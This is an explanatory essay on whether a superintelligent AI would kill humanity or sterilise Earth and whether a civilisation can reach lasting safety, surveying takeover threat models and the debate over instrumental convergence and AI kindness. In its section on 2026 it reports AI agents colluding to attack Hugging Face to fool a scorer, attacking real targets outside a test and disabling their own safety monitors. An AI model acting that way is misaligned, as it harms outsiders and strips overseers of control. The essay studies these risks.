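# Would a superintelligent AI exterminate life, and can any civilisation make itself permanently safe?

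## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including strategy and engineering. None exists, but several companies are trying to build one. Philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, the companies themselves have asked two questions about it. The first is whether a superintelligence that took power on Earth would kill every human, or even all life on the planet, on purpose or as a by-product of other work. The second is whether any civilisation, human or not, can reach a point where hostile AI and similar threats can no longer destroy it.

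A reassuring answer to the first question does not settle the second. Suppose that a company builds a superintelligence, loses control of it, and finds that the machine leaves people alone. The company has then learned how one machine behaves. Another company, a government or the machine itself may build the next one with quite different aims, and the one after that. Lasting safety requires that no AI built later, by anyone, would destroy the civilisation, and "anyone" takes in builders on planets that humans have never heard of. (If it turned out that every superintelligence would kill, the requirement would be harsher still: nobody may ever build one.)

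A short-term version of this worry appears in arguments about regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", where the outcome depends on how each of them builds it. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Diario TI's Spanish-language report on the essay, says he wants binding rules because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Over millions of years there are more possible builders, and each must meet the same requirement.

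### Misalignment, takeover and loss of control

A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls far short of "superintelligence", and so does a system slightly cleverer than the cleverest person. Some of the literature sets a lower threshold. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, discusses "superhuman" systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Conclusions about such systems may not apply to a superintelligence, and vice versa.

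An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. A machine's "aims", or what it "wants", are the outcomes it steers towards, and the words imply nothing about feelings. Steering comes in degrees. Grace imagines a range that runs from a thermostat, to a cleverer thermostat that can also work the windows, to, near the far end, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and running a mining empire. Fears about superintelligence mostly concern machines towards that far end.

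Misalignment is also different from misuse. If a doomsday cult trains an AI to design a plague and the AI designs one, the AI is not misaligned, because it has done what its developers intended. This case falls outside the first question, which is about what an AI would do with power of its own. It falls within the second, because a permanently safe civilisation would have to survive misuse as well as misalignment.

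In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power held by Earth's civilisation. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post that tries to estimate how many people would die in such an event, excludes cases where AIs acquire their power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. It also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humanity, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

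Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not anyone dies. A lasting takeover is disempowerment by definition, but people could also lose control in gentler ways. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company reasons that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control.

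People might also hand over control, or give up on keeping it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, in which everybody dies.

### Four worlds after a takeover

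That employee's distinction is easy to overlook because people use words like "doom" for everything from lost elections to a dead planet. Four imaginary worlds help distinguish the outcomes.

In one scenario, the AIs set aside a reserve where a few million people live in comfort but never have any say over anything outside it. This is disempowerment without extinction. Human survival also doesn't guarantee that much other life survives. Redwood Research describes a case in which AIs boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere but keep humans alive in a shelter.

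Human extinction means the death of every human, whatever happens to other life. An engineered disease that killed every human but infected no other species would cause human extinction, even though the forests would survive and begin to grow over the cities.

The definition of extinction needs more detail once machines can copy minds. Redwood Research counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it and it is complete within 300 years. It counts people as alive if they agreed to have a machine scan their brains and run them as software, and as dead if a machine rewired them against their will into wholly different characters. Under this definition, humanity could survive with no human bodies left, or be extinct while healthy human bodies remain. Most arguments about extinction do not depend on such cases, but two probability estimates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

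In the third world, the surface is bare rock, the seas are gone, and only microbes deep in the crust survive. A vast number of cells are still alive, though most people would say that the AIs had destroyed all life on Earth. The distinction between destroying surface life and destroying all life matters in practice because a plan that kills every large animal may leave the deep microbes untouched, and a new biosphere might evolve from them given enough time.

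In the fourth, nothing is left alive, because the AIs have heated the planet all the way through or taken it apart for materials. Redwood Research lists disassembling the Earth among the things that a large enough industrial expansion might involve. Only this case is planetary sterilisation, the destruction of all life on a planet, including microbes. It entails human extinction unless some humans live elsewhere.

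The broadest term, existential catastrophe, means extinction or any other permanent destruction of a civilisation's long-term potential. The second, third and fourth worlds clearly qualify. The reserve is harder to classify. Redwood Research expects that a future under misaligned AIs would probably be much less good even if people survived, and on that view the reserve qualifies too. Someone who thinks people could flourish indefinitely under a kind machine ruler might not call every form of disempowerment a catastrophe. Unlike "extinction" and "sterilisation", then, the term involves a judgement about what is worth having, and some disagreements about the probability of existential catastrophe are disagreements about that judgement.

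The term "existential catastrophe" also applies only to civilisations. A machine that sterilised a planet inhabited only by bacteria would destroy a biosphere without causing an existential catastrophe, unless the bacteria counted as the beginning of a civilisation.

### Could, would, and elsewhere

"Superintelligence will wipe out life" combines at least three claims. The first is that an AI *could* kill everyone, which depends on weapons, factories, biology and how many places people can hide. The second is that it *would* want to, which depends on its aims. The third is that it would go on to other planets, which requires spaceflight over enormous distances and a reason to travel.

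Either of the first two claims can be true without the other. Nuclear powers could flatten many cities that they have no wish to harm, and a misaligned program on a disconnected laptop might have terrible aims but never hurt anyone. The word "want" is also too narrow, since a machine might kill people with no interest in their deaths, as builders kill the ants on a construction site. The claim about aims therefore has to cover whether the machine would act in ways that leave everyone dead, even as a side effect of pursuing something else.

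Grace's outline of the standard argument separates what AI systems want from what they can do. The first step is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. The second is that the outcomes they seek will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. The third is that a set of such systems could take control of the future from humans. Grace says they might do this by destroying humanity rapidly, or by gradually accumulating power and resources until they control the future. The gradual route does not require them to kill anybody, and a crowded universe could be as worthless as an empty one, so a reader could accept every step and still think that people would survive.

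"Would" is also ambiguous about how many superintelligences would kill everyone. It may mean all of them, most of them, or one in a hundred. These are very different risks for somebody facing a single takeover, but even one in a hundred may be enough to destroy a civilisation that hopes to last while others go on building superintelligences.

The claim about other planets is independent of what happens on Earth. An AI might kill all humans and stay in the solar system. Or it might spare humans, out of some leftover regard for its makers, and send self-replicating machines (machines that build copies of themselves from materials they find) to mine planets whose inhabitants it has no regard for. A self-replicating spacecraft that destroys life or civilisations is called a deadly probe, or a "berserker", a name from science fiction. Probes launched after a takeover might add little to the harm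 already done to people on Earth, but they are the only way the takeover would affect a civilisation around another star. That civilisation could not stop others from launching probes by controlling its own AI research.

### Three senses of "safe"

Someone who calls a civilisation safe may mean that a catastrophe is impossible, in the same way that finding a largest prime number is impossible. Or they may mean that the total risk over all future time is negligible, or only that the risk is low this century.

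Amodei gives up on the strictest sense, writing that risks can never fall to precisely zero, though the right choices can make them very small. That leaves open how long they must stay small, which matters because even a small risk adds up over long periods. A civilisation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction in each century is safe by the standard of a single century. If that chance never changes, though, the civilisation has about a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed within a thousand centuries, roughly a third of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

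Existential security is a state in which the total risk of existential catastrophe over all future time is low. A civilisation that has it is also safe this century, since the risk in one century cannot exceed the total. But a civilisation can be safe this century without having existential security, as the one-in-a-thousand case shows. A catastrophe could still happen to a civilisation that has existential security, because low risk is not zero risk.

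Most current proposals for AI safety address the shortest of these time scales. Diario TI describes Amodei's suggested "speed limit", an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to advance the next ones, with an exception for safety work. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models pass successive thresholds of capability. Measures like these might get a civilisation through a dangerous decade, which it must survive to have any long-term future. But a civilisation could adopt all of them, do well for a hundred years, and still have no defence against a machine that somebody builds after that.

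### Where AI stood in December 2026

No AI system was a superintelligence at the start of December 2026, though the best ones could do some things that had recently required skilled specialists. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network on every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168, and adds that no security team was responding to the attack and that a configuration error had given the models an easier start than AISI intended. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra is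 its first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Amodei sees AI "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which is still some way from surpassing them in almost every domain by a wide margin. Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged that Astra had gained intelligence while becoming less useful in many respects. OpenAI's statement of 30 November looks "ahead to superintelligence". The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, who has a commercial interest in such forecasts, told a trade conference that the company's *next* class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Zvi, in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that they might not.

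## Reasons an AI might kill without hating anyone

Most people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone think it would do so as a side effect, because pursuing almost any aim on a large enough scale would ruin the conditions people need to live. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they call for a halt to the work that leads to superintelligence.

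The central idea, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final aims tend to seek the same means. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that plants forests both do better with more energy, and neither can do anything once it is switched off. Grace gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get their wish if everything were a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably at odds.

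### The premises and their weak points

The argument depends on a machine having aims that give no weight to people. Bostrom holds that intelligence and aims can vary independently, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If so, intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. Its developers would have to give it the right aims, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

Grace doubts that the errors would be large. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that if boredom were left out, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace replies that this is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Image generators that learned from photographs almost never forget the nose. People also differ in what they value, so a machine could have somewhat wrong values and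 still be no worse than a stranger with power. She does allow that the error could be of any size if a system understood it was in training and pretended to have the aims its developers wanted, because its real aims could then be almost anything.

A machine might also have a bad aim but pursue it only weakly. The argument works best for a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that could affect its score, which is nearly everything. Grace points out that no physical machine can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is too large. She calls the real things that push towards goals "pseudo-agents", and some of them push only weakly. She imagines a household robot that reliably tidies the house by following a huge list of reflexes (if in the hallway, move north). It would never search for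 strange new ways to tidy the house, and nothing in its design would make it pursue that goal more strongly.

Omohundro thought that a capable system would become more single-minded by itself. An agent with circular preferences can pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it started with and less money. A clever agent would notice the waste and repair its preferences. But Grace shows that a sensible-looking repair can fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas level with oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it sets the two equal. Its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs, so some pressure towards maximising remains, though its strength is unknown. Commercial pressure works the other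 way, since customers don't want a product that pursues their instructions to destructive lengths. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

This seems to be the most serious objection to the claim that *most* superintelligences would be deadly, but it is less reassuring about the most relentless one anyone ever builds. Grace herself expects companies to build machines more relentless than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people.

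The next premise is that more resources always help. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, quotes Yudkowsky's line that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". But some aims end at a certain point. In Grace's example, someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not save up to invest in better chess-playing. Companies seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to train machines that do.

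Bostrom argues that even an aim that looks easy to satisfy can give a machine reason to keep using resources. A machine that must produce exactly a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has done so, and it could always use more resources to recount them. This argument applies to a machine that maximises its probability of success, but not to one that stops at "good enough" or one whose aim expires. For example, if a machine's aim covers only what happens before Friday, conquering the solar system would not help it.

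Self-preservation follows more directly, because a machine that no longer runs cannot pursue its aim. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off even if it places no value on its own existence. That reason disappears if a copy, a successor with the same aim, or something else will finish the job, so the premise is strictly about the survival of the aim. This offers little reassurance to anyone trying to switch the machine off, because a machine that would give up one copy without resisting may still resist losing the last.

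Humanity alone may be no threat to a superintelligence, but people who have built one can build a rival to it, and Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post, writing that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion. Another commenter thought there would be enough resources for several superintelligent police officers per human. If they are right, an established superintelligence has a reason to disempower people by disarming them for good, but no strong reason to kill them. Soares's premise is much stronger for a machine whose position is still insecure.

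Together, the premises support the claim that a superintelligence would probably destroy people if it wanted something large and lasting, pursued it relentlessly and was wholly indifferent to them. Soares says that his post covers only the indifferent machine, and that the claim that an AI is unlikely to care about people at all needs a separate argument.

### Killing to win power or to keep it

An AI might kill people because their deaths would help it take control. Redwood Research expects the death toll to depend on how strong the AI is, and it could range from almost nobody to most of humanity. An AI that could quickly disarm every army would not need to kill anyone. A weaker one might have little chance of winning without killing a great many people. It might also win only partial control, find that humans still posed some threat, and exterminate most of them to secure its position.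 Failed takeover attempts would add to the deaths. If many rogue AIs were at large, it would also be more likely that at least one of them stood to gain from something like a pandemic.

So on this route the weaker machines are the bloodier ones, which is the opposite of what people usually fear. There is some pressure towards restraint as well: Redwood Research notes that an AI might avoid killing in order to keep human allies during a transition. (The allies would do well to ask what happens after the transition.)

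Fights among AIs could be worse for people than a fight between AIs and people. Expanding a few days sooner hardly changes how much AIs as a group can eventually own, but it can decide which AI owns it. Christiano argued that AIs at war with each other might therefore take resources from humans or expand recklessly, and he considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Who is right depends on how evenly matched the leading AIs would be when one of them tried to take over, and nobody has good evidence about that.

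An AI that kills for power also has little reason to continue once it has removed serious resistance, and a few thousand survivors scattered across the Arctic could offer very little. Unless the AI fears what their descendants might build, this motive is more likely to lead to billions of deaths than to extinction, regardless of whether killing everyone is feasible.

### Killing as a by-product of industry

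An AI could kill people through industrial growth without thinking about them at all. Redwood Research argues that an AI's expanding industry would kill humans by default unless the AI had some motive to spare them.

Life on Earth is worth little as fuel. Soares recalls, from a figure he has not rechecked in years, that burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. A machine could collect that energy only once, but Soares argues that a completely indifferent one would still take the small gain. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error, and thinks it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate.

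A rough calculation, made for this report as an illustration using standard round figures, shows how soon that could happen. Sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun at about 1,360 watts per square metre. Multiplying that by the area of Earth's disc and subtracting the 30 per cent or so that the planet reflects gives about 1.2×10^17 W absorbed. Humanity uses a little over 600 exajoules of energy a year, or about 2×10^13 W, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Absorbed sunlight is therefore about 6,000 times humanity's waste heat. Since 2^12 is 4,096 and 2^13 is 8,192, the two would be equal after between 12 and 13 doublings of energy use.

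A planet in balance radiates away as much heat as it receives, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Earth's effective temperature, meaning the temperature of a perfect radiator that gives off the same heat, is about 255 K (−18 °C). With waste heat W in watts, it becomes

T = 255 K × (1 + W / 1.2×10^17)^(1/4)

When waste heat equals sunlight, the bracket is 2. The fourth root of 2 is about 1.19, so the effective temperature rises to 303 K (30 °C).

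| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 6 | 1% | 0.7 K |
| 9 | 9% | 5 K |
| 12 | 68% | 35 K |
| 13 | 137% | 61 K |

The atmosphere traps heat, so the ground is currently about 33 K warmer than the effective temperature. If that gap stayed the same, an effective temperature of 303 K would mean an average surface temperature of about 63 °C. The true figure would be higher, since warmer seas give off more water vapour, which also traps heat. People would be unable to live outdoors long before the planet got that hot. Most of the damage comes in the last few doublings, and an industry that had so far warmed the planet by less than a degree might be only six doublings from making it uninhabitable.

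At 2 per cent growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years and the whole process takes about 440 years. If self-replicating machines doubled their industry every year, the process would take less than 13 years.

The calculation assumes that the extra energy comes from a source such as nuclear fusion, or from collectors in space that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect sunlight that the planet would have absorbed anyway. Even an Earth that reflected no sunlight would have an effective temperature only about 24 K higher than today's. Panels across every field would kill people through starvation rather than heat. Too much heat would also make the machines' electronics fail, though they could tolerate much more heat than people can.

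An industry that kept doubling would in any case have to leave the planet soon. The Sun gives off about 3.8×10^26 W, some three billion times what Earth absorbs. Leaving wouldn't necessarily save anybody because, as Soares observes, life on Earth would freeze if an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors.

Redwood Research takes seriously the possibility that the AI would have no interest in growth, but finds that this changes little. If several AIs hold power and only some want rapid growth, it will happen unless the others negotiate a limit with them or fight to stop it. An AI with no interest in expanding could also kill people through whatever else it chose to do. Whether the AI has any motive to hold back matters most on this route, since it would give up very little by doing so.

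### Killing as an aim

An AI might care about people in a way that is as bad as wanting them dead, or worse. People feature constantly in AI training, which could leave a system with a distorted preference about them. If an AI wanted every brain to approve of it, for example, it might forcibly rewire people, which Redwood Research counts as death. A commenter on the post imagined crude simulations of humans that praise the AI around the clock. Soares makes a similar point by analogy. Humans who decided to preserve nature might then redesign it, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that was similarly fond of humanity might keep an improved copy and discard the original.

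There is some evidence that training can give a model dispositions that extend beyond the original task. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian report that relays an article in Fortune, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and the model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. But a willingness to break rules is far from a preference about what happens to humanity. Redwood Research suspects that an AI that reflected on its values would settle on something less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive. That may be right, but it is a guess, because no machine has yet revised its values in a way that anyone could study.

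Threats could also make people's deaths a goal. An AI might threaten humans to make other humans back down, or to extract something from a third party that cares about them, such as another AI or a distant civilisation. The AI would have no quarrel with the victims, and would gain nothing from their deaths if the other side gave in. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, so an AI that relies on threats has a reason to carry some of them out. Redwood Research thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

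A third possibility is that an AI, or a person with an AI's help, sets out to end all suffering by ending life. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that if our only duty is to minimise suffering, a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly ought to use it. He meant this as an objection to the principle, and most people who give special weight to suffering also think that killing is wrong, or that people's wish to go on living matters. An AI built to maximise a single measure would not take these other considerations into account. If its developers rewarded it for reducing the number of creatures in pain, it would get the highest possible score on a planet with no life.

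An AI that aimed to end suffering would have to sterilise the whole planet. It could not spare animals or even the deep microbes, whose descendants might one day suffer. It would then move on to any other inhabited planets. A power-seeking AI could ignore the microbes, and an industrial one would kill them only if they were in the way of its work.

Nobody knows how common such a motive would be among superintelligences. Redwood Research attributes only a small fraction of the expected deaths to all active wishes to kill combined. Even if training rarely produced a machine with this motive by accident, a human who wanted to end all suffering could commission one, which would be a case of misuse.

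### What AI agents were after in 2026

Some evidence about motive now comes from real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI set many AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, to solve computer-security puzzles, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' recorded reasoning.

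They concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents already had a general way to produce correct answers without solving the puzzles, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for information that would help them fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

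In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. AI systems did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. Sixty-six of the 100 were also interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. Often they had no clear idea of how the attack would help and only hoped to find something useful. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Agents with a narrow aim sought general-purpose means, and in doing so harmed a company that had nothing to do with their tasks.

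The evidence on self-preservation is more mixed. Several agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. One reasoned that its own prospects were already close to zero and concluded: "Sacrifice rational." This fits the version of the premise in which an AI protects its aim rather than any individual copy of itself. The agents also seemed to have some concern for right and wrong. Some asked whether the attack was ethical, one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But such doubts rarely changed what agents did, and Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human.

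The way OpenAI marked the tasks may explain part of this. Financiarul reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve its puzzle received the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or got caught cheating, so it faced no extra penalty for trying to cheat.

None of this shows that the agents wanted to harm people or hold power permanently. They worked for days on aims that ended with a test score, close to the short-term aims that Grace suggested would keep AI systems from grand schemes. She may be right about grand schemes, but short-term aims did not prevent a large, coordinated attack on an outsider, and a superintelligence could do far more damage in the same few days.

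Later in July the UK's AISI had its own incident. In 10 of 122 runs of a security evaluation covering seven models, an agent acted against real targets outside the test (Shivam, 2026, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*). AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had asked the agents to hack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the figures are weak evidence of how often similar actions would occur in ordinary use. AISI has found no resulting harm (iTnews, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). In one run Mythos 5 judged that its surroundings were probably real but then apparently treated two unconnected software developers as part of the exercise.

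In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation to test the charitable reading that the model was confused about what was real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

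This result bears on Grace's analogy with faces. A system can learn what people value well enough to answer questions about it and still act against those values when its task conflicts with them. If a superintelligence had the same gap between knowledge and action, it could know exactly what its factories were doing to the climate and keep building them. We don't know whether the gap would persist, because the agents of 2026 came from particular training methods and later agents may be trained with better or worse ones.

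Even developers cannot always tell what goals their agents are pursuing. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had switched off or weakened the systems monitoring them. The company did not yet know whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might fix overzealousness, but a tendency to evade monitoring would be an early case of what Omohundro predicted, a machine that removes whatever might interfere with its work.

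## Reasons an AI might leave people alive

After a takeover, an AI could keep humanity alive with a very small share of the resources within its reach. Paul Christiano made this point in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessing that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Even a faint preference for people to live, or to die, would outweigh a gain that small. Christiano therefore thinks the argument should be about whether an AI would have any such preference, a question Soares's post mostly leaves aside.

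Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, estimates how long keeping people alive would delay an AI. Industry growing at full speed would make Earth unlivable, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow down while it moved them somewhere safe. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

A delay costs something because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep slipping out of reach. In round figures, a probe that left today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now about 16 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year for each year of delay. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of reachable space lost is about three times the relative change in radius:

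share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 / 16 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5 billion

A month's delay loses an AI about one part in 64 billion of what it could otherwise gain. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano thinks most societies would happily spend much more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

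None of this helps if the AI has no wish at all for people to survive. In 2024 Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argued against the popular claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a hole big enough to keep Earth in sunlight, it would give up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, which is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people alive, it wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep eight billion people going, and Earth absorbs about 150,000 times that much sunlight.

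Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. One of them suggested imagining instead that Arnault seizes your company, which earned $77 a year, and makes billions from it, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that the essay's critics were picking one charitable cause out of a huge number, since a superintelligence would have many predecessors and many other species to consider, and humans would stand out mainly to humans. Another reader replied that humans would stand out as the species that started AI. Zack Davis, a commenter who accepted that a wholly indifferent AI would spare nobody, complained that the essay did not address Christiano's argument that an AI might care a little.

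An AI could also leave people alone because it didn't want much. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that keep trying when a problem is hard. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the secret file. He also argues that a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get its work done. Grace's household robot, which runs on a long list of reflexes, would not do that. But the argument about companies doesn't depend on what lazy AIs do, because a single ambitious AI is enough for it to apply, even if many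 others are modest.

### Would training leave any kindness behind?

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean spending at least a little of one's resources to help weaker beings get what they want. He thinks humanity spends well over a millionth of its resources this way. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has been able to study, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than humans. Their preferences will probably be messy, and a tiny amount of kindness takes so few resources that training would put almost no pressure on AIs to lose it. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind.

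Yudkowsky answers, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness came from a particular history that AIs don't share. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replies that a list of ten separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other kinds of mind will have their own lists. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the causes in an AI's history would produce kindness. Christiano also concedes that evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to see where it was wasted, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become cleverer. Enough training in situations where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

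Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that kindness benefits humans partly because people can often tell who really cares about them and who only wants a deal, and those who only want a deal do worse. An AI that had already taken over would no longer need anyone's trust, so this pressure to be kind would be gone, although a kind disposition it had picked up earlier might remain. Soares allows that if such caring turns out to be easy to instil, an AI could cooperate with people without sharing their taste in art or humour.

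Soares's main objection is that a slight concern for people could take many forms, most of which would go badly. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, which would turn out well only for the most careful people. Or it might grant a baby's wishes, and then someone would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship, because he would prefer those creatures to the fish as they are now.

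Christiano answers that ordinary helpers try something else when they notice that people hate their help. He thinks only an unusual sort of utilitarian would go ahead regardless. Soares had expected an AI to kill existing people, but said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking it would keep them around and change them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* proposed something less demanding than kindness, a general habit of respecting the boundaries of any creature whose interests matter. This habit would give an AI no reason to create humans if there weren't any, but it would stop the AI from trampling on existing humans, or on intelligent octopuses. Leaving people alone also requires much less judgement than helping them, so the proposal avoids most of the difficulties Soares raises.

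Training that leaves an AI with a trace of human kindness may also leave it with a trace of human cruelty. Wei Dai, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, asked why an AI that was one trillionth kind would not also get one trillionth of its satisfaction from its enemies' suffering or from power over others. He thought he might prefer that such an AI killed everyone. Christiano had already said that he was setting spite aside. The argument that an AI might spare people because doing so would take few of its resources gives small preferences a great deal of influence, including bad ones.

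The AI agents of 2026 offer a little evidence. The moral doubts of those that attacked Hugging Face were mostly too weak to make them give up a test score, but that is a much larger sacrifice than a billionth of one's resources. The agents may have cared enough to make the smaller sacrifice, but nobody has tested that.

### Promises and trade

People could try to bargain with an AI before it takes over, for example by offering not to resist if it promises to protect them later. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the AI should be expected to break the promise, because it probably wouldn't have anything like a human sense of honour and nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence. The page adds that the AI would have no reason to spend a substantial fraction of the universe on people. They could ask for much less, but a wholly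 indifferent AI wouldn't give them even that. A promise is useful only if the AI has some habit of keeping promises, or if it cares about the opinion of somebody who is still strong enough to affect it.

After a takeover, people might hope to survive by selling the AI their work. This hope usually rests on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead swaps 30 extra buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours.

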